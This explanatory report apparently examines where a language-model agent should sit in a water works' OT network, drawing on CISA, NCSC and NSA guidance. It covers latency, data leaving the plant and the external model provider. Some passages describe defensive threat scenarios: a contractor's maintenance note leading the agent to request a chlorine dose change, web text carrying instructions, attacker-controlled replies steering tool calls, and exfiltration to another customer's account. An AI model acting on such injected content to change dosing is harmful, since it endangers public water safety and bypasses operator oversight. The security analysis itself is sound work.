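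Plant staff could start with the few machines that can reach level 2 or below. They can list the software and browser extensions on each and check the outbound traffic logs for connections to model providers. Asking the engineers which assistants they use also helps, if it comes without a threat of discipline. Scanning the plant network for assistants is a worse option because CISA warns that active scanning may knock old equipment offline, and a scan would probably not identify an assistant anyway.

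Once the works finds the assistant, the rule on temporarily connected devices applies. The laptop belongs in a zone of its own and should be separate from the one the engineer uses for email. A dedicated engineering laptop with no email, web access or assistant would avoid linking the control network to the internet. She could draft code with the assistant on her office laptop, review it, and transfer it through the works' existing file check.

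That arrangement slows her down, but an outright ban would slow her down more. CISA tells owners to keep short-term access timely, because delays lead staff to set up their own tools. If the works bans assistants without offering an alternative, some engineers will probably keep using them and stop mentioning it.

### What the 2026 zero-trust guidance adds

The zone map assigns trust mostly by location. Anything inside the chlorine zone can talk to the chlorine PLC, and the conduits control what gets in. An assistant on an authorised laptop gets past these controls because it is already inside the zone. Zero trust security removes this automatic trust and checks each request by identity, context and risk. NERC's *Zero Trust For Electric OT*, a white paper from the body that sets reliability standards for North American electricity grids, states, "Network location alone does not imply trust."

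Two US documents from 2026 apply the approach to OT. The fuller one, the April guide from CISA and its partners, keeps the zone map. It describes segmentation as one of the most effective controls in OT but "not foolproof", because staff can bridge air gaps and write firewall rules that are too loose. Owners should therefore treat segmentation as a policy to enforce continuously. The guide also rejects copying office zero-trust products wholesale into plants as "neither reasonable nor feasible". It is not about language-model agents, and the device agents it discusses are monitoring software.

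For the works, the most useful idea in the guide is permission for individual tags. The agent can have its own account that reads the 40 or so tags that matter to chlorine and writes to one, the dose setpoint, so it does not need general SCADA access. An intruder who steals the account's credentials cannot use them to control the filter pumps. A separate account also lets staff tell the agent's actions from the engineer's and switch off either one's access without affecting the other's.

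The old chlorine PLC cannot check who sent a request, so the SCADA server or the write tool server has to, and the network has to block every other path to the PLC. The guide also requires emergency access, so operators must be able to override the dose immediately, even if the identity system is down.

The guide's rule against directly connecting the office and OT identity systems causes a more awkward problem. CISA cites the Volt Typhoon hacking group, which steals credentials from office networks, and warns that intruders can use shared accounts to cross into OT. But the agent needs an office account to search the maintenance notes and an OT account to write the dose. If the agent program holds both credentials, an intruder on its server can use them to cross into OT, which the separation was meant to prevent. The works can keep each credential on a separate tool server, so that the agent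 program can request a search or a dose change without holding either credential.

Even then, identity checks do not remove the connection between the zones. When the contractor's note leads the agent to request a new dose, the request passes because it comes from the right account and changes the one tag that account may write. Checking the context of a request can help more. The write tool server could refuse changes when the operator has not logged in or when the analyser is out for calibration.

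The second document is an October sheet from the NSA, *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, it is mainly for military, national-security and defence-industry networks. The NSA also recommends it to people who protect other critical infrastructure, but its announcement gave no deadline, and a civilian water company does not have to follow the sheet. ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale* reports that the sheet contains 84 activities, including 26 high-impact steps that organisations can take now.

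The NSA sheet addresses artificial intelligence more directly than the April guide does. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it warns that adding AI to OT creates new attack surfaces and new opportunities for disruption. It also extends verification from users and devices to workflows and communications. This suits agents, because an agent's account may be genuine even when its sequence of steps makes no sense. An executive order of 29 September told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so it may help to search for both when looking for later federal guidance.

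A gateway that checks every request could interrupt the plant if its rules are wrong. At the event MeriTalk covered, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, another vendor, suggested that agencies first run gateways in monitoring-only mode and tighten the rules gradually. The works can do this with fairly little work, because the connection table already lists everything the agent should be doing. During the trial, if a request doesn't match any row, either the table is wrong or nobody approved the connection.

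## Choosing the network level for the agent

The engineers at the works drew the agent program in the DMZ because the diagram had to show it somewhere. It could also run on an office server, beside the historian at level 3, on an operator's station at level 2 or, in theory, inside the chlorine PLC. Each step down gives the agent, and anyone who takes it over, fresher data and a shorter path to the dosing pump. The works can choose the model endpoint's location separately.

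### How long an answer takes

Agents are too slow for some network levels, regardless of security. An agent usually has to call the model several times and wait for each reply. In *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues timed a group of cooperating agents on a simulated network of small nuclear reactors. A supervising agent assigns work to specialist agents, which look for security weaknesses and suggest repairs, and an auditing agent checks the report before the user sees it. A session succeeds if the report passes every check, such as rating a weakness correctly and refusing an unsafe command.

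| Model | One reactor | Three reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.7 seconds, 84% success | 39.1 seconds, 72% success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.2 seconds, 92% success | 74.8 seconds, 86% success |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.4 seconds, 96% success | 115.6 seconds, 91% success |

The team ran 25 sessions for each combination of model and reactor count. Some success rates, such as 91%, do not match a whole number of sessions out of 25, so the accuracy figures are less precise than they look. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer faster or run more rounds in the same time. Explaining one alarm is also a smaller job than auditing a reactor network. For planning, the works assumes an answer can take up to two minutes.

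If the chlorine PLC repeats its program every 100 milliseconds, it would complete 187 cycles during the fastest of those answers and 1,156 during the slowest. A SCADA server that polls every 5 seconds would collect between 3 and 23 sets of readings during one answer. Two minutes is still acceptable for a proposal to change the dose, because the water spends half an hour in the contact tank.

Delays matter more for alarms. When the low-chlorine alarm sounds at the tank outlet, underdosed water is already flowing to the town, and at 400 cubic metres an hour, about 13 cubic metres leave during a two-minute delay. The alarm must therefore reach the operator through SCADA immediately, and the agent's explanation can follow when it is ready. The PLC should handle any automatic response, such as starting a standby pump.

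### The enterprise network, working on exported data

At level 4, the agent program would run on an office server and read the historian copy in the DMZ. Office PCs already fetch readings from that copy, and the maintenance system is also on the office network, so the agent would need few new conduits. It would have no connection to any plant system, so it could not write to one.

Placing the agent on the office network fits CISA's advice best. CISA prefers designs that push data or summaries out of the plant, because they leave the AI system no standing route back in. Where data must reach business networks, it recommends one-way transfers and audited staging buffers. An office agent would keep working even if the plant installed a data diode on its boundary.

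But the agent can use only data that somebody has exported. *Industrial AI Assistant* (Warda, 2026) describes an assistant from the industrial software company AVEVA that answers questions from data in CONNECT, AVEVA's cloud platform. Warda's rule for users is "If there's no data, there's no answer", and AVEVA plans to add alarms and other data types later. At the works, someone would have to export the alarm list as well as the tag values. The exported data also has to be recent. If the historian pushed new readings every 15 minutes, the agent might explain a new alarm using readings taken before anything went wrong.

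The control room is also a problem because its SCADA stations at level 2 and its browser screen at level 3 may not connect directly to the office network. The works could put an office PC there, which would keep the networks separate, but operators would then copy proposed doses into SCADA by hand.

An intruder who took over this agent would get years of plant data and could mislead the people who rely on it. Intruders who use stolen passwords or malicious email also usually start on the office network. A DMZ would still separate the intruder from the water controls. If the agent stopped, some reports would be late.

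### The DMZ

In the DMZ, the agent reads the historian copy from a neighbouring machine, and level 3 can push alarms to it as they occur. Operators can open the agent's web page from the browser screen in the control room because level 3 is next to the DMZ. The agent cannot reach the SCADA server unless somebody builds a write conduit.

The drawback is the long connection table from the first draft, with traffic to the plant, the office and the model. A buffer network should contain few machines that communicate with both sides. *AI Powered OT DevOps* (Hawkes, 2026), a presentation by an AVEVA product manager, lists "Depopulate the DMZs" among its security practices. An agent program adds to the population, needs frequent updates and reads text written by outsiders.

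An intruder on the agent server could attack whatever shares its segment, which in the works' DMZ includes the jump host. Putting the agent server in a separate segment, with a firewall between it and the jump host, closes that route.

If the agent server fails, SCADA and the PLCs continue as before, but the operators lose the agent's explanations. If the agent sends too many queries, it slows down the historian copy and the office reports that use it, while the original historian keeps recording.

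### Site operations, level 3

An agent placed beside the historian could read data that is only seconds old. It would also be one level above the SCADA server, so a write conduit between them would satisfy NIST's rule about adjacent levels. The outward connections are harder, because contexts have to leave the plant through a relay and maintenance notes have to come in from the office.

The agent could also harm the historian without any intruder. Hawkes imagines someone asking an agent to analyse one boiler over the past month. The agent searches all the tags, finds 200 boilers, requests a month of history for every one of them, times out, and then tries again one boiler at a time. He warns that this could overwhelm a production historian. His chart of the load is only an illustration, but the data volumes at the works support his warning. If the historian stores a reading for each of 4,000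 tags every 5 seconds, it collects 69 million readings a day and about 2 billion a month. Six hours of the chlorine tag is only 4,320 readings. A tool server can refuse requests above a certain size, and at level 3 it would have to.

An intruder on this server would share a network with the historian and have a short route to SCADA. In an interview for Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Mike Carr of the remote-access vendor Xona Systems advises manufacturers to isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment. An agent at level 3 with a write conduit is hard to reconcile with that advice. If the agent stopped, the plant would lose no more than if the agent were in the DMZ.

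### An operator or engineering station, level 2

On an operator's station, the agent could see live values and alarms and show its explanation next to them. Unless it had its own account, it would act with the operator's rights, and an intruder who controlled it could send any setpoint the operator could. An engineering station would be a worse place for the agent, because that station can change the PLC's program.

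An agent at level 2 that calls an outside model needs a relay at level 3 and another in the DMZ. A model on the station itself would avoid those conduits but needs much better hardware than many plants have. Busch (2025), in *Industrial GenAI*, a Siemens presentation, listed "Many edge resources not equipped to run LLM" among the obstacles to adoption. That November, Rockwell Automation (2025) announced a nine-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards, which it says runs on HMI panels, engineers' computers and servers, including at sites with no outside connection.

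The agent is fast enough for this level because a person reads its output. The bigger concern is the load it puts on the computer it runs on. If the agent uses up the memory of the station that displays the alarms, the operator may lose sight of the process during the event the agent is trying to explain. An agent at this level should therefore run on a separate computer.

### The controller, level 1

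A language model in the dosing loop would leave the PLC waiting hundreds of cycles for each reply. The PLC would need a fallback dose while it waited, so it might as well use its existing setpoint. If the agent stopped and the engineers had not programmed the fallback properly, chlorination could stop too. An intruder who controlled the agent would control the pump, and the operator would have no chance to refuse a bad value. CISA advises caution with AI systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before the operators notice.

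Other kinds of AI run at the lower network levels. CISA notes that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Siemens describes a camera and local computer on the shop floor that inspect more than 100 product variants. Models like these take input in a fixed format and return a number or a category. They don't read maintenance notes or decide which tool to call next, so their use at level 1 doesn't set a precedent for running a language-model agent there.

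### What the nine agencies' table means

The principles that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 include a table of AI uses by Purdue level.

| Purdue level | Uses in the agencies' table |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Agents and language models that improve business workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together, for example to detect threats |
| 3 | Models that predict maintenance needs from historian data; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
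| 2 | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble in SCADA data |
| 1 | Small predictive models on some PLCs and other controllers |
| 0 | Sensors and other field devices as a source of data for models |

CISA says that predictive models are typical at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. This is a description of practice, though a vendor or an auditor may quote it as a rule. CISA calls the table's entries examples of "established and potential" uses, and the document is voluntary. A reviewer therefore cannot reject an agent in the DMZ solely because the table puts language models higher up, and a vendor cannot cite the level 3 row as permission. That row covers recommendations to operators, which are close to the dose proposals at the works, but it does not specify what kind of model makes them.

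CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical industrial decisions and a model can invent a plausible but false answer.

CISA does not define a safety decision, so the works has to define it. CISA's definition of safety mentions systems that deliver chemical agents, and a chlorine pump is one. A language model that set the dose would therefore be making a safety decision under any sensible reading. If the model proposes a dose and a trained operator checks it against the trends, the operator makes the decision. It is less clear who decides when the agent attributes a low-chlorine alarm to a dirty sensor and a busy operator accepts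 that explanation. The works can avoid this problem with a standing rule that the operator treats every low-chlorine alarm as real until a second measurement shows otherwise.

### Where vendors put their agents

Product names are a poor guide to placement. AVEVA's Historian Agent, for example, contains no language model. It is a program that publishes historian data to CONNECT (Middleton, 2025, *Common HMI/SCADA Portfolio Components Roadmap*), so on the zone map it is a conduit out of level 3. AVEVA's assistant does use a language model, and it works on the published data in CONNECT.

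Several products instead let a customer's own agent query the historian. Afshari (2026), in *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure*, describes a tool server for the PI System, AVEVA's historian family for large enterprises, and a companion AI server that connects to a language model the customer chooses. Flow Software offers a tool server as an add-on to its historian and lists desktop programs such as Claude Desktop among the agents that can use it. A desktop agent runs wherever the user's PC is, so a historian at level 3 could serve an agent on a laptop in the accounts department unless a firewall prevents it.

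AVEVA's conference listing *Enhancing Maintenance with model content protocol (MCP) for PI Server* describes such a connection at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The company gives agents access to tags, past readings and recorded events so that staff can query this data in ordinary language, and it is using the connection to extend predictive maintenance across its gas turbines. The listing does not mention write access.

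Other vendors put the agent inside the control software or next to it. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for Ovation, its control platform for power and water plants, with a launch planned for the autumn. One summarises alarms when hundreds arrive at once, which is close to what the works wants. Emerson builds the agents into the operators' tools and says they take action with human approval, but it doesn't say where the language model runs. If a water company already uses Ovation, the software may determine the agent's network level. CISA suggests asking vendors whether AI features can run on site without continuous internet access, and whether the operator can turn them off.

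In a Siemens reference architecture for its WinCC OA SCADA software, a gateway collects data from field equipment and passes it to SCADA, which connects through an MCP server to cloud models from several providers. Siemens lists "Controlled execution of operational commands" among the benefits. That could mean anything from an approval screen to a list of permitted commands, and the difference matters more than the rest of the architecture. By contrast, *Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot*, an article on Manufacturing.net, reports that Siemens plans to bundle its copilot for plant operations with an industrial PC, so that the copilot needs no internet connection and the data stays on the shop floor.

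These documents show what companies offer but tell us much less about what plants run. Roadmaps change, and Emerson's evidence is two early cases at unnamed plants. In one, an agent found in seconds a failed start-up condition that would previously have taken hours to trace. Still, the offers have moved below the levels that the agencies, in December 2025, called typical for language models. The agents mostly read and recommend, and only Siemens's WinCC OA design explicitly includes commands.

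### Whether the Purdue levels still fit

Cloud services and edge computing (processing data on site, near the machines) have made it harder to say which level a program belongs to. ProcessOnline's *Siemens announces turnkey industrial edge AI solution* (2026) describes a ready-built data centre for factories that combines virtualised OT applications with hardware for AI. One such machine could run SCADA, a historian and a language model together, so assigning it a single level would make little sense. CISA also reports that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A level 1 device that needs such a connection would go against Mathezer's advice about internet access.

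Rodiles Delgado and colleagues also argue that layered networks are rigid and limit how quickly a plant can respond to an attack. They see more promise in virtual network segments that engineers can reconfigure as needs change. Their experiment timed agents but did not compare a layered network with a more flexible one, so it did not measure the effect of this rigidity.

Vendors also have commercial reasons to want fewer barriers. Middleton shows separate logins for the SCADA, DMZ and corporate networks, then a design with one login for all three. He notes that the single login simplifies identity management and "Expands connectivity needs". That expansion is a problem for a plant that wants to confine an intruder with an office password to the corporate network.

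CISA calls the Purdue model "still a widely accepted framework" for understanding how OT and IT relate. Hawkes keeps Purdue levels and the DMZ in his security recommendations, although most of his talk is about connecting agents to control systems. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation told Food Engineering that AI doesn't fundamentally change how manufacturers should manage cybersecurity. In the same article, Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics says that his company's automation systems are largely disconnected from the internet, so AI will help first with configuration work, such as drawing symbols for operators' screens. He also expects language models that run entirely on site.

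Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, makes the strongest case in that article, arguing for zones. He argues that if the owner allows only listed connections, AI embedded in a product cannot communicate outside its zone, and that a plant that follows IEC 62443 should have little risk from it. This holds for a vendor's assistant that tries to contact its maker without permission, but it does not cover an agent that needs outside connections to do its job, because the owner has to allow those. The contractor's maintenance note from the earlier example travels over such a connection.

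Much of the dispute arises because a Purdue level can mean either where software runs or how directly a system affects the process. Edge servers and cloud services have weakened the first meaning, but the levels still rank systems by their effect on the process, since a false value at the chlorine PLC does more harm than one in an office report. The levels are therefore still useful for asking what a compromised agent could reach, but firewall rules should follow the zones.

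### The choice at the works

The works keeps the agent program in the DMZ, on a server in its own segment. Level 3 pushes each alarm to the agent immediately and new readings to the historian copy every minute, which is frequent enough for dosing. Operators read the agent's explanations on the browser screen at level 3, and the SCADA system raises alarms without waiting for an explanation.

The office network was a close second because it would need fewer new conduits and would follow CISA's preference more fully. But the control room would need an office PC, and the agent would share a network with every email account in the company. Level 3 would give slightly fresher readings, which the works doesn't need, and would expose the production historian to careless queries. At level 2, the agent would gain the operators' rights or compete with their screens for memory. The agent would answer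 too slowly for the PLC.

CISA also asks owners to check whether an established tool would do the job before they choose AI. The works applies this check to the dose, which depends mostly on numbers that a simple formula can handle. The agent keeps the task because the reasons for a change are sometimes in the maintenance notes, but an engineer also sets up a formula to calculate a dose from the same readings. Operators see both figures and work out the dose themselves if the two differ by much.

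The write tool server from the first draft stays switched off for now. The agent can propose a dose, but the works will not open a conduit from the DMZ to SCADA until it has decided what that conduit may carry. The choice of level would also change if the water company replaced the firewall between level 3 and the DMZ with a data diode. Operators could then no longer open the agent's page from level 3, and the agent program might as well move to the office network.

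## What a call to an outside model does to the separation

The agent at the works sits in its own DMZ segment with the write tool off, but its model runs in a provider's data centre, so every explanation takes at least one round trip to another company. The firewall lets the agent server open encrypted connections to the provider and blocks anyone outside from opening a connection to the agent server. Engineers usually call such a rule "outbound only", but despite the name, the model's replies still come in over the connections the agent server opens.

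### One call, step by step

Suppose the low-chlorine alarm sounds at six in the morning. The alarm forwarder pushes it to the agent program, which then makes its first call.

1. The agent program has the provider's name but needs its numerical address. It asks a name server, which looks up the name on the internet and returns the address.
2. The agent program opens a connection to that address. The provider's server presents a certificate, the agent program checks it, and the two machines agree on encryption keys. The firewall sees that the connection started inside and records it as a permitted session.
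3. The agent program sends the account's key and the context.
4. The provider's server sends the model's reply back through the same session. The reply contains a tool call for the last six hours of the chlorine tag.
5. The agent program passes the call to the historian tool server, which runs the query.
6. The agent program sends a second request, which contains everything from the first plus the tool call and 4,320 chlorine readings.

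The firewall makes its decision at step 2. According to NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026), a firewall that tracks connections can admit return traffic without a separate rule, so the reply at step 4 gets in. The firewall cannot decrypt the reply because only the agent program and the provider hold the keys.

Step 5 runs on the works' own machines, so engineers can add checks there. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* both describe the model producing a request and the customer's code carrying it out.

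Without such checks, though, the code runs whatever tool calls the reply contains. In Anthropic's standard loop, the agent program keeps running tools as long as each reply's stop reason is a tool call. A field in a message from outside therefore determines whether a program inside the plant's buffer network takes another step. OpenAI advises programmers to assume that a reply contains several tool calls, so a single reply could start a historian query and a maintenance search together.

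The outside model's reply determines which tool the agent runs next and with what values, whereas a script that copies the river level from a website does the same thing whatever the number is. Even with the write tool off, somebody who controlled the replies could choose which data left the plant next and what the operator read. With the tool on, they could also choose the dose, within whatever limits the engineers had set.

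The explanation then crosses a second firewall in the same way, as return traffic, when the operator's browser at level 3 opens a connection to the agent's page in the DMZ. Text generated in the provider's data centre has now reached the control room, although no rule on either firewall lets an outside machine open a connection.

Some tools run outside the plant's code. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and certain other tools on its own servers, and one request can trigger several searches before the reply arrives. If the works turned on web search, text from public websites could enter the model's context even though the firewall allowed connections only to the provider's address. The works leaves these tools off, partly because such text can contain instructions, which a later section covers.

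### Three ways to connect

The direct call is one of three patterns that a plant might use to exchange data with the outside.

| Pattern | Can it carry a question and its answer? | What can come into the plant over it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection opened from inside | Yes | Anything the far end puts in its replies |
| Brokered connection | Yes | Replies that the broker's rules allow |
| One-way transfer outward | No | Nothing |

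NCSC says that all connections with the OT environment should start as outbound connections from inside it, which avoids exposing open ports at the edge of the plant or between its internal zones. An agent server that follows this rule accepts no connections from strangers, unlike the 499 HMIs that Santander Pelaez found open to anyone on the public internet. The rule still leaves one company, the model provider, at the other end of the session.

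The side that opens a connection need not be the side that sends the commands, as some newer products show. With OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*, a customer runs a small client program inside the private network. The client opens an outbound connection, repeatedly checks OpenAI for waiting requests, forwards each one to a private tool server and posts the answer back. ChatGPT and other OpenAI products can then use the tool server even though the firewall has no inbound port open. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* works similarly.

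If someone at the plant installed such a client beside the historian tool server, queries would come in from the provider while the firewall log showed only outbound connections. The agent program could not check these queries because the loop would run on the provider's side, so the tool server would have to do all the checking. A reviewer who asks only whether the software needs an inbound port would get the same answer, no, for this tunnel as for a program that uploads temperature readings.

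**Brokered connections.** NCSC recommends a broker for outside parties that need access to OT equipment, such as a vendor giving remote support. The works can also use a broker for outbound connections. The agent program connects to a relay, and the relay opens its own session to the model provider. Because the agent's session ends at the relay, the relay can read the text, refuse a request, keep a record and cut the link. NCSC warns that any device handling decrypted traffic is in a position of significant trust, since an intruder who takes it over can read that traffic too.

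A relay can check a model's tool calls much better than its explanations to the operator. NCSC recommends comparing data with a schema, a description of the permitted structure and values, and allowing only what fits. A tool call has a tool name, a tag name and a time range, and the relay can compare each with a list. But a schema can't determine whether an explanation such as "The outlet sensor is probably dirty" is true.

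Ginter, in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, raises a similar problem for control commands. He imagines an AI system in the cloud that writes optimised values straight into PLCs, and asks whether a firewall inspecting the traffic could realistically judge whether the values are safe. He would rather the AI send a simpler value, such as "low" or "high", to a system inside the plant that turns it into a safe setting. He concedes that most plants have to use whatever protocol their vendors supply.

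**One-way transfer.** A data diode that only lets data out of the plant would stop the traced call at step 1, because the name server's answer could not get back. Storing the provider's address in the agent program would not help, because the encrypted session at step 2 also needs messages in both directions, and the model's answer could not get back in.

Engineers sometimes suggest adding a second diode that points inward, which NCSC calls an anti-pattern when software on the trusted side processes the incoming content and coordinates the exchange, as it would for an API call. Ginter explains that command-and-control loops use this kind of round trip, in which malicious software inside a network calls out for orders and carries them out. He writes for Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, but his reading matches the agencies' text. He does see customers send information in and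 out through separate gateways, but not for questions and answers.

A plant with a diode can still have an agent on the far side of it, as in the office placement the works considered. The question and the answer then both travel outside the protected network, and the answer can affect the process only if a person reads it and acts on it.

### Where the two sets of official advice differ

The January principles cover any connection to OT, while the principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 deal with AI. All eight agencies behind the January document also took part in the December one, along with the NSA's AI Security Center, so the two documents don't reflect a dispute between governments. But someone can quote a sentence from either document to defend a design that the rest of the advice discourages.

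The table compares both with an agent at level 3 that calls the provider directly, and with the agent at the works, which calls from the DMZ through a relay.

| Published | Advice | Direct call from level 3 | The works' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Open all connections from within OT | Met | Met while the write tool is off |
| January 2026 | Broker connections between OT and outside through a DMZ | Not met | Met |
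| January 2026 | Use outbound one-way flows where possible | Not met | Not met |
| January 2026 | Give analytics systems no direct control of OT equipment | Depends on the tools | Met while the write tool is off |
| December 2025 | Push data out without giving persistent access into OT | Partly met | Mostly met |
| December 2025 | Use one-way transfer and audited staging buffers to reach business networks | Not met | Has the buffer, but not one-way transfer |

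An ordinary API call therefore clearly meets only the rule about who opens the connection. The write tool would break that rule at the plant, because the agent program would have to open a connection from the DMZ into level 3.

The row on persistent access is harder to judge because CISA doesn't define the term. A call to a model closes within seconds, so a vendor could fairly say that it leaves no persistent connection. But the agent program opens a new session for every alarm and follows each reply, so anyone who controls the replies has a dependable way back in. CISA's stated aim is to keep the AI system from becoming "a persistent attack path into OT". By that standard, an agent that can write to SCADA fails however short its sessions are. An agent that can only read the historian copy and display text comes much closer to passing.

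NCSC describes the January principles as goals, not minimum requirements, and qualifies its advice on one-way flows with "where possible". The works can allow two-way flows and still have a defensible design, provided that its documents say so and give the reason, which here is that operators want to read explanations in the control room.

### The data that leaves

A plant can reject a bad reply from an outside model, but it cannot take back data it has already sent. In the traced alarm, the agent program sends out more data than most people would guess, because it resends the whole context with every request.

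Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and alarm come to 8 kilobytes. The agent asks for six hours of chlorine level and pump speed readings, which at 30 characters a reading add 130 kilobytes per tag, and for the maintenance log, which adds 10. Each request repeats the earlier content, so the four requests measure 8, 138, 268 and 278 kilobytes, and the works sends about 690 kilobytes to explain one alarm. The three tool calls that come back would fit in one kilobyte.

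However, the volume of data sent is a poor guide to its sensitivity. CISA separates process measurements, which are mostly of passing interest, from engineering configuration data such as network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams and safety information, which has lasting value to an attacker. The 8 kilobytes sent with every request, even one without readings, include the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. The instructions may explain how the dosing loop works and what its alarm limits are, and the tool descriptions list systems the agent can reach.

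Encryption protects the text on its way to the provider, but the provider has to decrypt it to run the model. CISA advises owners not to share sensitive data with externally hosted models. A strict reader could take that as a ban on calling outside models about anything important. Owners who go ahead should at least know where the provider stores the data, who can see it and which country's laws apply. They should also ask whether the provider trains models on the data, because CISA warns that a model could then retain short-lived readings for much longer.

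The works can also send less data. If the historian tool server returned five-minute averages, six hours of a tag would take 72 values instead of 4,320, and the works would send about 50 kilobytes for the same alarm. Averages can hide a brief drop that points to a faulty sensor, so the tool server should also return the lowest and highest reading in each interval. This fits CISA's preference for moving only the required features or summaries out of OT.

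Monitoring helps catch mistakes. CISA recommends recording how much data leaves and which machine and account sent it, and inspecting prompts for sensitive content. In Food Engineering, Matt Malone of the automation company Yokogawa suggests alerts for unusually large transfers. The alert threshold depends on the agent's normal traffic, which is another reason to keep that traffic small. If each call sent hundreds of kilobytes, a stolen week of readings would be hard to notice.

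### The provider as a new dependency

Before the agent arrived, the works could explain an alarm using only on-site equipment. Explaining one now also requires the internet line, the name server, a valid account and the provider's service. NCSC asks owners to record in the business case whether a new connection makes the system reliant on external services and therefore harder to isolate in an incident. It also asks whether staff can carry on manually and whether they have tested doing so.

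The works can answer these questions fairly comfortably at first. If the provider fails at six in the morning, SCADA still raises the alarm and the operator reads the trends, as operators did the year before. The answer may get worse even if nobody changes the network. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. After two years of ready-made explanations, a new operator might never have traced a low-chlorine alarm alone. The works would then depend on the provider far more than it did when the director approved the connection.

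Providers also change their products much faster than plants change their systems. OpenAI states that two of its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, support tool calling only through its Responses API. An agent program written for the older Chat Completions interface would need changes before it could use tools with either model. Such changes are routine in an office, but at a plant they would have to go through the management-of-change process again.

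Anthropic offers its tunnels as a research preview with no commitment on uptime, support or continuity, and may withdraw them at any time. The tunnels also rely on another company, the network provider Cloudflare, which makes no availability commitment for the underlying transport. These terms are reasonable for a trial, but a plant shouldn't make a routine task depend on the tunnels. Any outside connection also belongs in the isolation plan, which a later section covers.

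### One address for every customer

The firewall rule at the works permits traffic to the provider's address, which all of the provider's customers use. The firewall therefore cannot distinguish a request to the water company's account from a request to another customer's account.

An intruder on the agent server, or a careless engineer with a personal account, could therefore send plant data to the wrong customer's account without breaking the rule. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI security, reports that security researchers moved files into another customer's account by using an agent's permission to contact its provider.

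Providers can help close this gap. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a control for business customers in which the customer's proxy adds a header, a labelled line of text, to each request. The header lists the organisations whose accounts the network may use, and Anthropic rejects requests from any other account. The proxy has to decrypt the session to insert the header, which is another reason to use a relay.

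The control works only when the header is present, because a request without it "is not restricted", according to Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*. If a configuration error let the agent server bypass the relay, its requests would still go through and nobody would see a fault. The firewall should therefore allow only the relay to reach the provider. To test the control, Anthropic suggests that staff temporarily put somebody else's identifier on the list and confirm that their own account stops working. The works could repeat this test after each change to the relay.

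### The objection from cloud historians

Plants already send their readings to outside companies. AVEVA's Historian Agent, for example, publishes plant data to a cloud platform over a connection that the plant opens. A manager could reasonably ask why a language model needs more scrutiny than a service that continuously receives every tag.

The manager has a point about confidentiality. A company that publishes 4,000 tags to the cloud has already accepted most of the exposure that comes from sending six hours of two tags to a model provider. The agent also sends its standing instructions and the maintenance notes, which a historian normally doesn't hold, and a second company may receive the data. But chlorine readings that have been leaving the site for years are a weak reason to block the agent.

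An agent's call to an outside model differs from publishing plant readings because the agent needs the model's reply. Publishing needs little more than confirmation that the readings arrived, and nothing in the plant has to act on that confirmation. An engineer can test the difference by asking what would happen if a data diode replaced the firewall. With suitable software on each side of the diode, the readings would keep flowing. NCSC recommends this kind of one-way copying from the plant's historian to a second historian in the DMZ, where office systems can query it. The agent's call would fail because the diode would block the model's reply.

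Some cloud services may resemble the agent more than their owners realise. If staff can use a cloud historian's web page to change which tags the plant collects, that connection also carries instructions back into the plant and deserves the same review as the agent's.

An agent can read the cloud copy of the plant's data and call its model from there, as AVEVA's assistant already does. This leaves the plant's connections unchanged. The only drawbacks are that the agent lacks the most recent data and isn't available on a screen in the control room.

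### The objection from IEC 62443

Scott Reynolds, the past ISA president, told Food Engineering that plants following the standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". He argued that a firewall blocks any traffic the owner has not listed. That is true for a vendor's assistant that tries to connect to the vendor without permission, as long as the plant enforces strict outbound rules.

The same article cites an IBM study of data breaches in 2025, in which 13 percent of the organisations reported breaches involving AI models or applications, and 97 percent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. This seems to support Reynolds, because basic controls were missing in almost every case. But the breaches took place in business systems, and the article doesn't report how many organisations without a breach also lacked the controls, so the figures don't show how much a plant's zones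 would have helped.

The works' own agent is a harder case because the owner has permitted its connection. Blocking undeclared traffic does not stop a misleading reply that arrives over a declared conduit. Undeclared traffic can also use that conduit, since a request to a stranger's account goes to the approved address and port, and a reply that draws on a web search the owner never considered comes back the same way. The risk depends on whose account is at the far end and what the agent does with the answer, which a firewall rule about the path between two machines does not control.

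The problems in this section don't make the standard wrong. Its detailed assessment includes listing the threats to each conduit, and an owner who did that carefully would find these problems. Reynolds's assurance is too broad only if an owner takes it to mean that the work is finished once the conduit is drawn.

The works' connection table gives the destination, the protocol and "the whole context" for the model endpoint. The works should start by adding the provider account, the tools that a reply may call and the provider-run tools that must stay off, because an ordinary firewall rule doesn't record any of these.

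## Choosing where the model runs and building the connection to it

The works can avoid some of the problems with outside calls by choosing a different host for the model. There are four realistic hosts:

- a provider's public API, the internet address that all of the provider's customers use
- a private endpoint, which gives the same service an address inside a network that the customer controls
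- a server on site, running a model that the works has downloaded
- an edge device, meaning a small computer near the equipment, such as an industrial PC or an HMI panel, running a small model

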